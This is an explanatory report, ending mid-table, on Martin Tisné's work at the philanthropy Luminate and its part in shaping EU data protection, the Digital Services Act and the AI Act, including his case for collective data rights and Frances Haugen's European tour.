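# Martin Tisné's work at Luminate on European digital regulation and AI

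## Who is Martin Tisné, and what was his job at Luminate?

Martin Tisné (born January 1978) is a British and French advocate and grant-maker. He worked first on government transparency, then on data rights, and in recent years on how governments should steer artificial intelligence. From 2018 to 2023 he was a senior executive of Luminate, a philanthropic organisation funded by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Luminate also argues for laws in its own name. During those years the European Union wrote the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and most of the AI Act.

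Tisné's own contribution to Luminate's work on those laws is hard to isolate. He published essays under his own name, Luminate campaigned while he held a senior role there, and groups it funded also campaigned, though they would probably have done some of that without its money. When a clause in an EU law resembles something Tisné wrote, the resemblance alone does not show whether the idea came through his essays, Luminate's campaigning, the groups it funded, or another source.

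### Before Luminate

He read modern history at Oxford and took a master's degree in international relations at the London School of Economics, according to *Martin Tisné*, his entry in The Org's online staff directory. His early work was on corruption and foreign aid. He co-founded Integrity Watch Afghanistan, an anti-corruption group, and Publish What You Fund, which campaigns for aid donors to disclose where their money goes. *The Data Delusion* (2020), a paper he wrote for Luminate, lists both in its biographical note. He also founded and ran the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, a group of large foundations that funded work on open government.

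The Open Government Partnership, the best-known item on his CV, grew out of that club. Member governments work with civil society groups to draw up plans for becoming more open, and they accept outside review of whether they kept their promises. The partnership grew to more than 70 countries. Luminate's biography credits Tisné with founding it "alongside the Obama White House". The partnership's own page, *Martin Tisné*, says he incubated the project in 2010 and 2011 as director of the donor club, helped to found it, and then held a civil society seat on its steering committee until 2016. This more modest account is safer, since a partnership of governments needs governments to found it.

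His biographies also credit him with starting the G8 Open Data Charter, the International Open Data Charter and the G20's commitment to open data principles. All three are voluntary government commitments rather than laws, and none carries a fine, whereas a few years later he was asking for sanctions.

In 2012 he joined Omidyar Network, the investment and grant-making firm that Pierre Omidyar had set up in 2004. The Org lists him as director of policy there until 2016 and as an investment partner from 2016 to 2018. Luminate did not yet exist when he was director of policy. According to *Martin Tisne*, a profile on the development news site Devex, he worked in London and ran policy, advocacy strategy "and related investments" for the firm's programme on governance and citizen engagement. In Canberra he and the economist Nicholas Gruen presented *Open for Business*, a report that Open Knowledge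 Foundation's *The Business Case for Open Data* describes as the first attempt to quantify what open data could add to the G20's growth target. In April 2015 he joined the board of the Open Data Institute in London.

Tisné's work involved AI before he joined Luminate. Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman started a fund for research on AI in the public interest, and Tisné discussed it on television, according to Luminate's *Martin Tisné discusses recently launched Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund*.

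### His titles at Luminate, and when he left

Luminate split from Omidyar Network in late 2018, and Tisné went with it as a managing director. Managing director was a rank at Luminate, although in Britain the title usually means the person who runs the company. Stephen King was chief executive, and a launch report, Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network*, also calls Stacy Donohue, who spoke about the American work, a managing director.

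Luminate divided its work into four subject areas: civic empowerment, data and digital rights, financial transparency, and independent media. According to the note in *The Data Delusion*, in July 2020 Tisné was responsible for data and digital rights, for all work in Europe, and for policy and advocacy. A biography from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on data and AI, may be later. It calls him vice president and adds innovation to his responsibilities. European digital regulation fell under all three of his main responsibilities, so he was clearly the executive below King who answered for it. The biographies describe his job but do not show which grants he approved, which officials he met or which of Luminate's positions he drafted.

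Tisné was promoted from managing director to vice president sometime between mid-2020 and 2022, but the evidence doesn't give a more exact date. Luminate still called him managing director in July 2020. Connected by Data's *MyData Online 2022* lists him as vice president at Luminate Strategic Initiatives, the team that works, mainly in Europe, to change how large technology companies operate. The Org's date of October 2018 for the vice presidency cannot be right, most likely because the directory applied his latest title to his whole time at Luminate. Companies House's *Martin Adam Elysee TISNE* still gives his occupation as "Managing Director" in the entry for a directorship that began in October 2021, but people seldom update that field after first filling it in.

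Tisné left Luminate in two steps. He became chief executive of AI Collaborative in November 2023, according to Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Martin Tisné*, and resigned as a director of two Luminate companies on 18 March 2024. One was Luminate Strategic Initiatives. The other was Luminate Projects Limited, and Companies House's *LUMINATE PROJECTS LIMITED* lists him on the board from the company's first day, 30 January 2020, alongside King and the head of finance. No public page gives the last day of his staff job, so November 2023 is the sensible date to use. AI Collaborative, like Luminate, is part of The Omidyar Group, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné*.

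Tisné worked at Luminate throughout the negotiation of the Digital Services Act. He changed jobs about a month before negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, and was still on the two company boards when the European Parliament approved it in March 2024.

While at Luminate, he also held outside positions, so what he said in those years did not necessarily represent Luminate's views. According to The Org, he joined the UK's AI Council, which advised the British government, in May 2019. He sat on the steering committee of Reset, an organisation working on technology and democracy, and stayed on the Open Data Institute's board until March 2022.

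### Whose money it was, and how a funder can lobby

Luminate's money came from one family, the Omidyars. Its *Who we are* page names Pierre and Pam Omidyar as the founders. *Luminate Projects Limited*, a page on the company-data site Endole, lists Pierre Omidyar among the people with significant control of that company.

King explained the split from Omidyar Network in a 2019 interview with the philanthropy magazine Alliance. The programme had developed during the Arab Spring and the Obama administration, when its staff expected technology to make governments more open. Brexit, Trump's election and the rise of authoritarian leaders in 2016 shook that belief, and the board decided the work needed its own organisation. King also wanted more flexible support for grantees and "a more assertive voice". By his count, the team had put $306 million into about 230 organisations in 18 countries over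 ten years, and he expected around $60 million in grants and loans in 2019. Government Technology reports slightly higher figures of roughly $320 million and 240 groups.

Luminate had what King called a "dual chequebook": a charitable foundation under American tax law, which made the grants, and a limited liability company, which could buy stakes in businesses. Equity made up about 15% of the portfolio. King gave investment as the reason for the company, but a limited liability company can also pay for lobbying, which American tax law in effect stops a private foundation from doing. A foundation can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, provided the grant is not earmarked for lobbying.

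Luminate planned to use its freedom. In *Luminate* (2019), a sponsored question-and-answer page in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, King promised that it would spend more time on direct advocacy "for targeted policy goals", along with lawsuits chosen for their wider effect. Donohue said much the same at the launch.

In Britain, Luminate Strategic Initiatives is the name of both a team and a company, which was formed on 19 October 2021 with Tisné among its first directors. The company became a registered charity only in January 2024, after he had taken his next job. English law allows a charity to campaign for changes in the law that serve its purposes, but not for a political party. The purposes listed in the Charity Commission's *LUMINATE STRATEGIC INITIATIVES* include commenting on proposed human rights legislation and giving governments technical advice. But the charity spent only £30,710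 in 2024, while Luminate lists nine people on the team, including directors for policy and for litigation, so other parts of the organisation must have paid nearly all of the team's costs. One of them may have been Luminate Projects Limited, which Endole lists with four employees and a 2023 turnover of £24.45 million.

King said Luminate gave unrestricted grants wherever it could, which let recipients decide how to spend the money. His example from data and digital rights was Privacy International, a London campaign group that he credited with helping to tighten EU rules on exports of surveillance technology to repressive governments. The campaign was Privacy International's own. Luminate had real influence through its choice to fund a group whose aims it knew and liked, but that is different from writing the group's demands.

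### The three laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal ground, the best known being consent, and people have the right to see, correct and in some cases delete data about them. The European Commission proposed the regulation in January 2012, Parliament and Council adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Tisné traces it back through a 1995 EU directive to a 1978 French law. National data protection authorities enforce it, with fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover. The GDPR was already in force when Luminate opened, so Luminate could only press for better enforcement or for additions to it. Tisné wanted an addition, arguing that data protection law protects individuals but doesn't cover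 harm to groups.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online platforms handle illegal content, what they must disclose about advertising and recommendations, and how users can challenge their decisions. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, negotiators reached a deal in April 2022, and it became law that October. It has applied to the largest platforms since summer 2023 and in full since February 2024. The Commission supervises the largest platforms on those risk duties, and national regulators supervise the smaller ones. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

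The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and places separate duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other systems. The law applies in stages. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

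### How the EU agrees a law, and where outsiders can press

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. Before it does, it consults the public and publishes an assessment of the options. This is the best time for outsiders to suggest ideas, because everyone later argues over the Commission's text, and it is usually easier to keep a sentence in a draft than to add a new one.

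The draft then goes to the European Parliament and the Council. In the Parliament, whose members are directly elected, a committee takes charge of the draft and one member, the rapporteur, writes its amendments. Members from the other political groups shadow the rapporteur and negotiate over the amendments. A campaigner can brief these few people, suggest wording, or get their voters to write to them. In the Council, which represents the national governments, officials from the 27 member states work through the text until enough of them agree on a common position. To reach the Council, a campaigner needs contacts in Paris, Berlin and many other capitals, so a funder with grantees in several countries has an advantage.

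Negotiators for Parliament and the Council next meet privately with the Commission in sessions called trilogues. To influence the negotiations at this stage, an outside group depends on knowing someone in the talks or drawing enough public attention. Parliament and the Council must then approve the same text.

*Platform lobbying*, a study of how technology companies tried to shape the DSA between 2019 and 2022, sorts corporate influence into five strategies: seeking access to officials, building coalitions, mobilising stakeholders, public relations, and funding. Luminate lists its Strategic Initiatives team's activities as campaigns and media, "ecosystems and partnerships", litigation, and policy. Apart from litigation, a philanthropic funder and a platform company use rather similar methods in Brussels, though their aims differ.

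The EU keeps a public register that should make lobbying by Luminate and the technology companies comparable. Registered groups declare whom they represent and what resources they devote to lobbying. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear*, counted more than 17,000 such groups. According to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, Commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered groups. The guidelines also tie registration to long-term access passes for Parliament and to speaking at its committee hearings, but an unregistered group could still talk privately with a member. Web searches found no entry for Luminate, and so no declared spending or number of lobbyists to compare with the technology companies' figures, although Luminate may have been registered.

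## Why did he think data protection law was not enough?

Tisné argued that data protection law gives people control over data about themselves, while much of the harm they suffer comes from data about other people. He made this case under his own name in three texts between 2018 and 2021, and his demands grew more specific over that period.

### Against owning your data

Tisné began by arguing against a rival remedy, data ownership. In *It's time for a Bill of Data Rights*, which MIT Technology Review published in December 2018, he criticized the slogan "You own your data!" The legal scholar Eric Posner and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier wanted people to treat data as a possession, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Tim Cook of Apple had both said that users own theirs.

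Tisné argued that an insurer can do little with one person's data, so it combines that data with data from thousands of similar people, and an algorithm sorts everyone into categories such as "healthy runner, always on time". The algorithm may put someone in the wrong category because its training data was skewed or because that person is unusual. Owning their data won't correct the mistake, and keeping it secret won't help much, because the company can still draw conclusions about them from what it knows about everyone else.

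Tisné wanted rights over how organisations use data, regardless of who holds it. He proposed three: freedom from unreasonable surveillance, covert manipulation of one's behaviour, and unfair discrimination based on data. The wording echoes the American Bill of Rights. These were principles, and he did not specify a regulator or penalties to enforce them.

There is a serious case for letting people own their personal data, but an owner who sells still has to consent to the sale. Koenig (2018) uses the example of serfs in medieval France, who gave a lord most of what they produced in return for protection and the use of a mill, and had little real chance to refuse. He argues that property rights have protected individuals for millennia and should now extend to personal data. *Beyond Data Ownership*, a law review article, explains the problem with relying on consent: people don't know what they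 are giving away, they bargain from a weak position, and they can't foresee what a company will learn by combining their data with other data.

Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* imagines a better version, in which people bargain together through "data coalitions" and the law forces large companies to negotiate with them for the use of members' data. This would partly address Tisné's concern, because a big enough coalition would control the data companies need to make inferences. But if enough people stayed outside, companies could still learn from their data and apply the results to members.

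Privacy International, a Luminate grantee, also preferred data rights to data ownership. Fox Rothschild's *Data rights > data ownership?* reports that it did so because people keep their rights after sharing their data, and because those rights also cover the conclusions others draw from it. Privacy International thought the GDPR already provided strong rights and wanted to concentrate on making them easy to use. Tisné soon decided that making existing rights easy to use would not be enough.

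### The argument of *The Data Delusion*

Tisné set out his view most fully in *The Data Delusion*, which Luminate published in July 2020. He starts with the market, where Google and Facebook gain very little from any one person's data but a great deal from patterns across groups, because what similar people did helps predict what the next person will do.

Tisné argues that human rights law after the Second World War concentrated on protecting groups, most clearly through the new crime of genocide. In the 1970s, as computers spread, lawmakers moved towards individual privacy and consent. Technology companies later moved from analysing individuals to analysing groups, and they now profit from groups while the law still focuses on protecting individuals. Someone who refuses to join Facebook gains little, because Facebook can learn about them from the people around them, who have all joined.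 He concludes that machine learning makes an individual's refusal of consent "meaningless".

A model trained on data from millions of other people can predict what a person with certain traits will do. Refusing consent can make it harder to learn a person's traits, so "meaningless" is too strong. But refusal can't stop a company from building the model, or stop friends, shops and employers from supplying the missing details.

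Tisné made the same argument for a general audience by comparing data to carbon emissions. He had used the comparison briefly in 2018, in a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, and wrote a separate post about it after hearing a BBC radio debate about whether people were to blame for giving up their privacy. In *Data isn't the new oil, it's the new CO2*, he wrote that calling data "the new oil" suggests that each person has a valuable resource to sell. He thought pollution was a better comparison. His neighbour's car and a factory on another continent affect him more than his own emissions do, and in the same way "we are bound by other people's consent".

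The comparison between data and carbon dioxide works well as an argument against blaming individuals, but less well as a guide to policy. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and emitting less is better, whereas data harms fall on particular groups and collecting more data sometimes reduces them. For instance, an algorithm may make mistakes about a minority that was missing from its training data. Tisné's own proposals follow the comparison only loosely, since they set no cap on collection and concentrate on what organisations do with the data.

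### Three kinds of harm

Tisné divides the harms from data into individual, inferred and optimised.

An individual harm comes from data about the person who suffers it, as when an employer rejects an applicant because of the applicant's age. In his view, the law already deals with this reasonably well. The victim can often see what happened and knows whom to complain about.

An inferred harm happens when a system uses other people's data to place someone in a group. In his example, researchers used photographs that people had posted on an American dating site to develop software that could supposedly detect sexuality from a face. The victims are those whom the software later labels as gay, rightly or wrongly, while the people in the photographs may come to no harm.

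Optimised harm comes from whatever a machine-learning system is set to maximise. Tisné's example is YouTube. He repeats the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's argument that its recommendations lead viewers towards ever more extreme material, from jogging to ultramarathons or from political rallies to conspiracy theories. He cites a newspaper column and gives no figures for how often this happens. His more general point, that YouTube's system is built around its users and so takes no account of harm to anyone else, doesn't depend on such figures.

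The dating-site case is a weaker example than it looks, because labelling a particular man as gay means running his photograph through the software, and his photograph is personal data about him. The GDPR applies at that moment, and it gives extra protection to data about sexual orientation. But he'll probably never find out that it happened. The law doesn't cover cases where nobody handles data about the victims, as when a police force uses anonymised statistics to send more patrols to one district.

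### What he found missing in the GDPR

Four articles of the GDPR contain most of its rules on automated decisions. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to tell people how their data is used. Someone who faces an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, explains. Article 22 prohibits such decisions, with exceptions.

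Tisné read these articles as applying only if a decision is wholly automated, uses personal data and significantly affects the person. He noted that most automated decisions involve a human, even if that human barely looks at the computer's result. And a decision that is trivial for one person, such as which job advert to show, can matter a great deal when a system repeats it across a whole group.

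The law on human involvement has since moved closer to his view. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and left the lending decisions to banks. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank gives it a determining role (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). So a company can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to its client.

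The Commission later tried to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace the current prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left the change out. Even in its present form, the article covers only personal data and protects people individually.

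Tisné's own example from the courts was David Carroll, an American professor who used British data protection law to ask Cambridge Analytica for his data. Carroll then challenged the company's liquidation, because he thought the public had an interest in the answer, and lost. Tisné took this as proof that individuals struggle to get a remedy for collective harm, but it's weak evidence because the judge was deciding an insolvency case and held that only Carroll's interests as a creditor counted.

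### Facebook's ten dollars

To show how little one person's data is worth, Tisné wrote that Facebook earned $10 per "active daily user" in 2018, out of a net income of $22 billion. The total is right, but the figure per daily user is too low. Facebook's *Q4 2018 Earnings Release* (2019) gives a net income of $22.112 billion, an average of 1.52 billion daily users in December and 2.32 billion monthly users at the end of the year. That is about $14.50 per daily user and $9.50 per monthly user, so he most likely divided by monthly users and wrote "daily".

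The argument doesn't depend on this, because Facebook's profit per person is small either way and its total profit is enormous. His inference that the harm an individual can demonstrate is "thus minimal" is shaky, because Facebook's profit from a person doesn't measure that person's loss. Someone who never sees an advert for a good job could lose thousands, while Facebook makes a few cents from showing it to somebody else. The profit figure supports only the narrower claim that one person's departure costs Facebook almost nothing and so gives it no reason to change.

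### The Public Interest Data Bill

As a remedy, he proposed a new law, a Public Interest Data Bill. He outlined it on a single page, with no legal drafting.

- On transparency, firms and governments would open up the data and source code behind high-risk algorithms. Evidence of unequal effects on the population would decide which ones count as high-risk. They would also publish algorithmic impact assessments, which study how a system's decisions affect people and groups, before launch and regularly afterwards. These duties would cover partly automated decisions, small changes that add up, and data that isn't personal. Organisations would have to explain how the system reached a given decision, beyond describing the model in general.
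- On public participation, people would have a real say over the use of automated decisions, including through the impact assessments. Tisné wanted this input to be compulsory before an algorithm goes into use, because officials who merely consult people can ignore the answers.
- On sanctions, regulators would have the power to punish those who break the rules and enough money to do it. He included the bodies that enforce labour, discrimination and environmental law. Half of Europe's data protection regulators, he noted, had five technical experts or fewer.
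- On groups, organisations as well as individuals could ask for information. They could find out which factors a system applied to a group and, where appropriate, how much weight each one had.

Including non-personal data is the biggest departure from the GDPR, and it addresses the case of the police patrols. But the page doesn't specify how large the penalties would be, or who would decide if the public opposed a system that a government wanted. Some of these ideas have counterparts in the DSA and the AI Act.

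In his notes, Tisné credits the underlying theory to earlier scholars of "group privacy", and he thanks the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter for several points. He also thanks Privacy International, a group Luminate funded, for explaining Article 80(2) of the GDPR, which lets countries allow campaign groups to bring complaints without finding a victim first. He wrote that lobbying had made this provision optional and that only three of 28 countries had adopted it.

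### Suing as a group

The point about Article 80(2) was a footnote in 2020, but within a year legal action by groups was one of his two main proposals. The third text came out on 25 May 2021, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Big Tech is trespassing on privacy* summarises the text's opening example. Google had promised not to share health data from Fitbit devices with advertisers. Tisné considered this promise a distraction because Google doesn't depend on any one individual's data.

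In *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy*, Tisné recommended collective redress, meaning legal action on behalf of many people. The EU had just agreed that every member state must provide for it. He thought such cases could force companies to change even when each person's damages would be tiny, and cited the American lawsuits against tobacco companies.

His other recommendation was to build on France's 2016 Digital Republic law, which gives anyone who asks access to the source code of public-sector algorithms. Campaign groups can therefore request the code without first finding and representing what he called a "perfect plaintiff", someone who can prove personal harm. The two recommendations complement each other because a group would struggle to sue over an algorithm it could not inspect.

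But collective redress doesn't quite match the problem he had described. He wrote that class actions work best where there are thousands or millions of similar individual harms. They make small claims worth bringing, but don't by themselves give a legal claim to people who can't show that anyone misused their data.

### Replies from Latin America, and the defence of individual rights

Luminate published several replies to *The Data Delusion* from Latin America. The most useful came from InternetLab, a research centre in Brazil. In *A new balance for data protection*, Valente and Brito Cruz agreed with Tisné's diagnosis but noted that Brazilian law already protects "collective and diffuse interests" in consumer and environmental cases. They quoted a colleague's view that Brazil was ahead of Europe on collective protection and behind it on personal data. The legal gap Tisné described was therefore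 partly specific to Europe.

They also asked what "public interest" would mean in his bill. It could mean democracy, equality or human dignity, and these can conflict. A vague term gives officials a lot of discretion, which is dangerous where businesses have captured the government.

Luminate took this worry seriously in its summary of the replies. Tisné's account of a shift towards individual privacy in the 1970s doesn't fit a region that was then largely under military dictatorship, where "collective" control of data could mean control by the state. This is a strong objection to the bill, which relies on regulators almost throughout. Letting outside groups demand information helps a little, but only if somebody makes the government answer.

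American legal scholars disagree about the value of individual rights. Waldman (2022), in *Privacy's Rights Trap*, argues that they leave the work of protecting privacy to people who can't do it, lead everyone to see privacy as a personal responsibility, and crowd out better reforms. Viljoen (2021) wants to move from individual rights to more democratic institutions for governing data. Kaminski (2022), in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights*, replies that such rights are insufficient but necessary, partly because a system that relies only on central regulators fails in predictable ways.

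She later explained one of those failures on the legal blog Balkinization (2024), writing that regulators can grow too close to the companies they supervise, and that an individual's claim brings in a court that may take rights more seriously. The SCHUFA ruling supports her argument. It began when members of the public challenged a regulator's refusal to act, and it changed the legal position of credit scoring across the EU.

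Tisné's considered view was close to Kaminski's. Marietje Schaake, the Dutch former MEP who had edited *The Data Delusion*, interviewed him about it for Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. In their *Q&A*, he called individual privacy "a necessary, but not sufficient foundation stone". He sounds more like Waldman when he calls refusing consent meaningless.

### *Lloyd v Google*

In the same interview, Tisné worried that cases like Richard Lloyd's suit against Google in England would "fail to stick" because they had to depend on individual experiences. Lloyd was suing on behalf of about four million iPhone users, and the Court of Appeal had by then let his claim go ahead.

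Lloyd alleged that Google had secretly tracked the users' browsing for several months in 2011 and 2012 so that advertisers could target them. He proposed the same sum for everyone, £750 each or about £3 billion in all, without looking at anyone's circumstances.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in November 2021. *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021) held that the law required proof that a person had suffered financial loss or distress, so losing control of one's data wasn't enough. Lloyd also had to show what Google had unlawfully done with each person's data. The court said he could have brought one case to establish that Google broke the law, followed by individual claims for money. It said he hadn't done so "doubtless" because proving each loss separately would cost too much.

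So Tisné was right about the result and the reason for it, though the court was applying Britain's Data Protection Act of 1998, which the GDPR had since replaced. Lloyd's case was also easier than the ones Tisné cared about most, since each iPhone user was complaining about data from their own phone. People who suffer an inferred harm would find it harder still to show what a company did with data about them.

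### Does the gap remain in EU law?

The Representative Actions Directive, which Tisné welcomed in 2021, has applied since 2023. It requires member states to let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, both for court orders to stop a practice and for compensation. It covers breaches of the GDPR and, through an amendment in the AI Act, breaches of that Act as well. In a German case against Meta, the Court of Justice confirmed that national law may let consumer groups sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from any particular user.

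That makes it much easier to stop an unlawful practice, but compensation is harder to get. Nikiforov (2025), in *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap*, compares the three laws and finds that they fit together badly. The GDPR gives remedies to identifiable people whose data has been processed. The directive protects consumers. The AI Act repeatedly mentions harm to "groups of persons", but offers only individual complaints and leaves collective claims to the directive. He concludes that groups constructed by an algorithm from anonymised data lose the most, because they have no meaningful access to compensation.

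Tisné's own examples illustrate this. A woman rejected by a hiring system is looking for work, so she generally isn't a consumer under the directive. People whom face-analysis software labels as gay could claim under the GDPR, but they would first have to discover that they had been labelled. YouTube's viewers are consumers and have the best chance of the three, but someone harmed by what those viewers came to believe has almost no chance.

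Nikiforov recommends including affected people in collective claims automatically unless they opt out, extending these claims beyond consumers, and adding an explicit right to represent groups under the AI Act. The Netherlands already has an opt-out system, and a Dutch foundation has used it to sue Oracle and Salesforce over advertising data on behalf of about ten million internet users. These changes would help people who have a legal claim but no practical way to bring it. They would not help the residents of the over-policed district if no law forbids what the police did, so Tisné wanted new duties as well as new lawsuits.

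Campaigners are fairly hopeful about the lawsuits. Ursula Pachl of the privacy group noyb sees "a lot of potential" in them, PYMNTS reports, because a large company's illegal practice probably affects everybody in Europe in the same way. But a lack of money may limit the lawsuits. Cases against technology companies need expensive experts, as the academic blog Transformative Private Law points out, and countries differ on whether outside investors may fund such cases. An organisation that loses must usually pay the other side's costs too.

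## What did Luminate do while the Digital Services Act was written?

Luminate's best-documented contribution to the DSA was helping to pay for other people's lobbying. It helped fund Reset, a technology and democracy group, and Tisné sat on Reset's steering committee. In autumn 2021, while the European Parliament was deciding how to amend the Commission's draft, Reset guided the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen around Europe. Luminate also called for new rules in its own name.

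Tisné was the executive in charge of Luminate's European and policy work, but a web search found no statement about the DSA under his name. Two of his three essays on data came out before the Commission proposed the law.

### The goals of Luminate Strategic Initiatives

Luminate says its Strategic Initiatives team wants regulation to stop platforms from tracking and targeting people in ways that amplify harmful and illegal content, and to end the automated promotion of content that is illegal, harmful or against a platform's own rules. The team makes grants, starts new organisations where it sees gaps, and works with European campaigners who can rally the public behind enforcement. This description is undated, but it was probably written after Tisné left because its staff list doesn't include him, so the team's goals may have been different in 2021.

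The first aim is narrower than the complete ban on tracking-based advertising that some campaigners wanted. Luminate's wording wouldn't affect a shop that uses people's browsing history to sell them shoes, because the shop isn't amplifying anything harmful.

### Frances Haugen's tour

Haugen had been a product manager at Facebook, on a team that dealt with election misinformation. Facebook shut the team down after the 2020 American election, and she contacted The Wall Street Journal soon afterwards. According to the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*, she disclosed thousands of internal documents, some of them about the damage Instagram was doing to teenagers' mental health. The newspaper began publishing in September 2021, and she testified to the US Senate in early October. Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta, denied that it put profits before safety and said she hadn't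 worked on many of the projects she discussed.

Luminate responded with an unsigned statement, *New evidence of Facebook harms must lead to greater oversight*, which was out by 21 October, when Fast Company quoted it. Luminate described toxic content as a symptom of platforms designing their products to hold people's attention and selling that attention to advertisers. It wanted rules on design and on ways of making money, whatever kind of speech was involved, and a law making companies disclose how their products work. The statement doesn't mention the DSA. Its argument is close to Tisné's idea of optimised harm, but the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, whom Luminate quoted, had made similar arguments for years.

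The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower* summarises a Politico report that Luminate was overseeing Haugen's press and government relations in Europe, and that Omidyar had given $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid, the group that provided her lawyers. He made that gift in 2020, before she went public, so it is weak evidence that he was paying for her case in particular. Her American spokesman ran public affairs for the Center for Humane Technology, which Omidyar also funded.

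Three weeks later Politico published a fuller account, *The world's most professional whistleblower* (Scott and Kayali, 2021), which described Reset as the organiser. It reported that Reset drew up a list of countries and lawmakers for Haugen, suggested whom she should meet, and paid for flights and hotels. She saw ministers in Paris, Berlin and London. Reset's founder, Ben Scott, said that Reset did not help fund her legal defence, that it supported only her work outside the United States, and that she often rejected its suggestions. Some officials, including the EU commissioner Thierry Breton, approached her themselves.

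The two reports differ over who ran the European operation. Ben Scott spoke on the record and in detail, so Reset most likely did the work and Luminate helped pay for it. Luminate and the Sandler Foundation, an American donor, together gave Reset up to $10 million a year. Some later accounts, including one by Evans in the Tampa Free Press, attribute the whole sum to Luminate. Neither Scott and Kayali nor The Hill mentions Tisné. He very probably knew about the tour, given his job and his seat at Reset, but what he did for it, if anything, isn't public.

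### The hearing, and what it changed

Haugen appeared before several committees of the European Parliament on 8 November 2021. She told members that the DSA could become a "global gold standard" if it was strong on transparency, oversight and enforcement. She wanted platforms to publish data on how they rank content and target advertising, to assess their own risks openly, and to limit how often users can reshare a post. She also warned against exemptions for media organisations and trade secrets.

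She disappointed some of her keenest supporters on advertising. The Next Web (2021) reported that she cautioned against an outright ban on targeted adverts and preferred to let users choose. *Big Tech tries to soften the blow of Europe's looming crackdown* (Carpenter, 2021) described the dismay of those who wanted the ban. Her position supports Ben Scott's claim that she made up her own mind, although it isn't clear whether Reset itself wanted a complete ban.

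Opinions differ on how much Haugen's visit mattered. Three Commission officials told Politico that Europe had debated her ideas, including more transparency, for years. Two policymakers thought her meetings were mostly public relations but admitted that she had given new energy to the push for tougher rules. Anna Cavazzini, who chaired the committee in charge of the DSA, said in a statement published by the European Parliament that Haugen's testimony would inform the committee's work. Members later rejected two proposals that Haugen had opposed, a broad exemption for trade secrets and special protection for media content, but European campaign groups had been fighting both too.

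Those groups had mixed feelings about her. EDRi's *Platform Regulation* (2021) valued her evidence about Facebook but found that her ideas for Europe reflected a career in data science and at very large Silicon Valley platforms. On 8 December, 21 organisations, including the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, noyb, and the Polish digital rights foundation Panoptykon, wrote to ask her for a conversation and for access to the documents. They complained that they often lacked the evidence they needed for their campaigns. The text of the letter is in the International Commission of Jurists' *Engaging with civil society after Facebook revelations* (2021). By then Haugen had been meeting ministers and legislators for weeks, while these experienced campaigners were still asking to talk to her. She had given priority to places with laws pending, which made sense if the aim was to influence the DSA.

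### The campaign against tracking-based advertising

Platforms earn most of their money by showing people adverts chosen with data about their behaviour. Campaigners wanted the DSA to stop this. They argued that the practice invades privacy, lets advertisers exploit illness or bereavement, and rewards platforms for keeping people online to collect more data.

The environmental and human rights group Global Witness commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 2,034 regular social media users in France and Germany in early 2021. Of those surveyed, 57% wanted no personalised adverts, and another 26% objected only to political ones. Only 11% were happy for companies to target them using their personal data, and 74% wanted independent audits of platforms' algorithms.

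A second YouGov poll, of 617 leaders of small and medium-sized businesses in the same two countries, addressed the industry's argument that a ban would hurt small firms. Prettner, Al Ghussain and Palstra published the results for Amnesty International and Global Witness in *Don't let Big Tech fool you*, during the week of Parliament's vote in January 2022. Three in four leaders said tracking-based adverts undermine privacy and other human rights. More than two thirds felt they had no choice but to advertise with Google and Facebook, and almost eight in ten wanted stricter rules on using personal data for adverts.

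YouGov is a reputable pollster, but campaigners paid for both polls, chose what to ask, and released the results to influence a vote. The polls covered only two of the 27 member states. The published summaries report no answers on what people would give up to end tracking, such as free services or, for a business, cheap access to customers. The second article's headline claim that small businesses "don't want surveillance advertising" therefore goes too far. Its figures show that owners dislike the practice and feel trapped by two companies, but those owners may still fear losing the adverts.

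More than 100 groups had joined a network called People vs Big Tech, which lobbied members, organised protests and collected tens of thousands of signatures. Luminate may have funded some of this work, since it backs European campaigners, but searches turned up no record of a grant to the network, to Amnesty or to Global Witness. The polls and the demand for a ban came from those groups.

### What the campaigners got

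The Commission had left the demand for a complete ban out of its proposal, but Parliament's amendments of January 2022 included part of it. That month, the People vs Big Tech network regretted a missed "historic opportunity" in its *DSA Reactive*, but welcomed a ban on using sensitive data for adverts and wider access to platforms' data. The final law kept both measures in some form.

| What campaigners or Haugen wanted | What the DSA requires |
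|---|---|
| An end to tracking-based advertising | No adverts based on profiling children, or on profiling anyone by sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation |
| Public assessments of the risks platforms create | Yearly assessments by the largest platforms, which must also reduce the risks and publish a report, with confidential parts removed |
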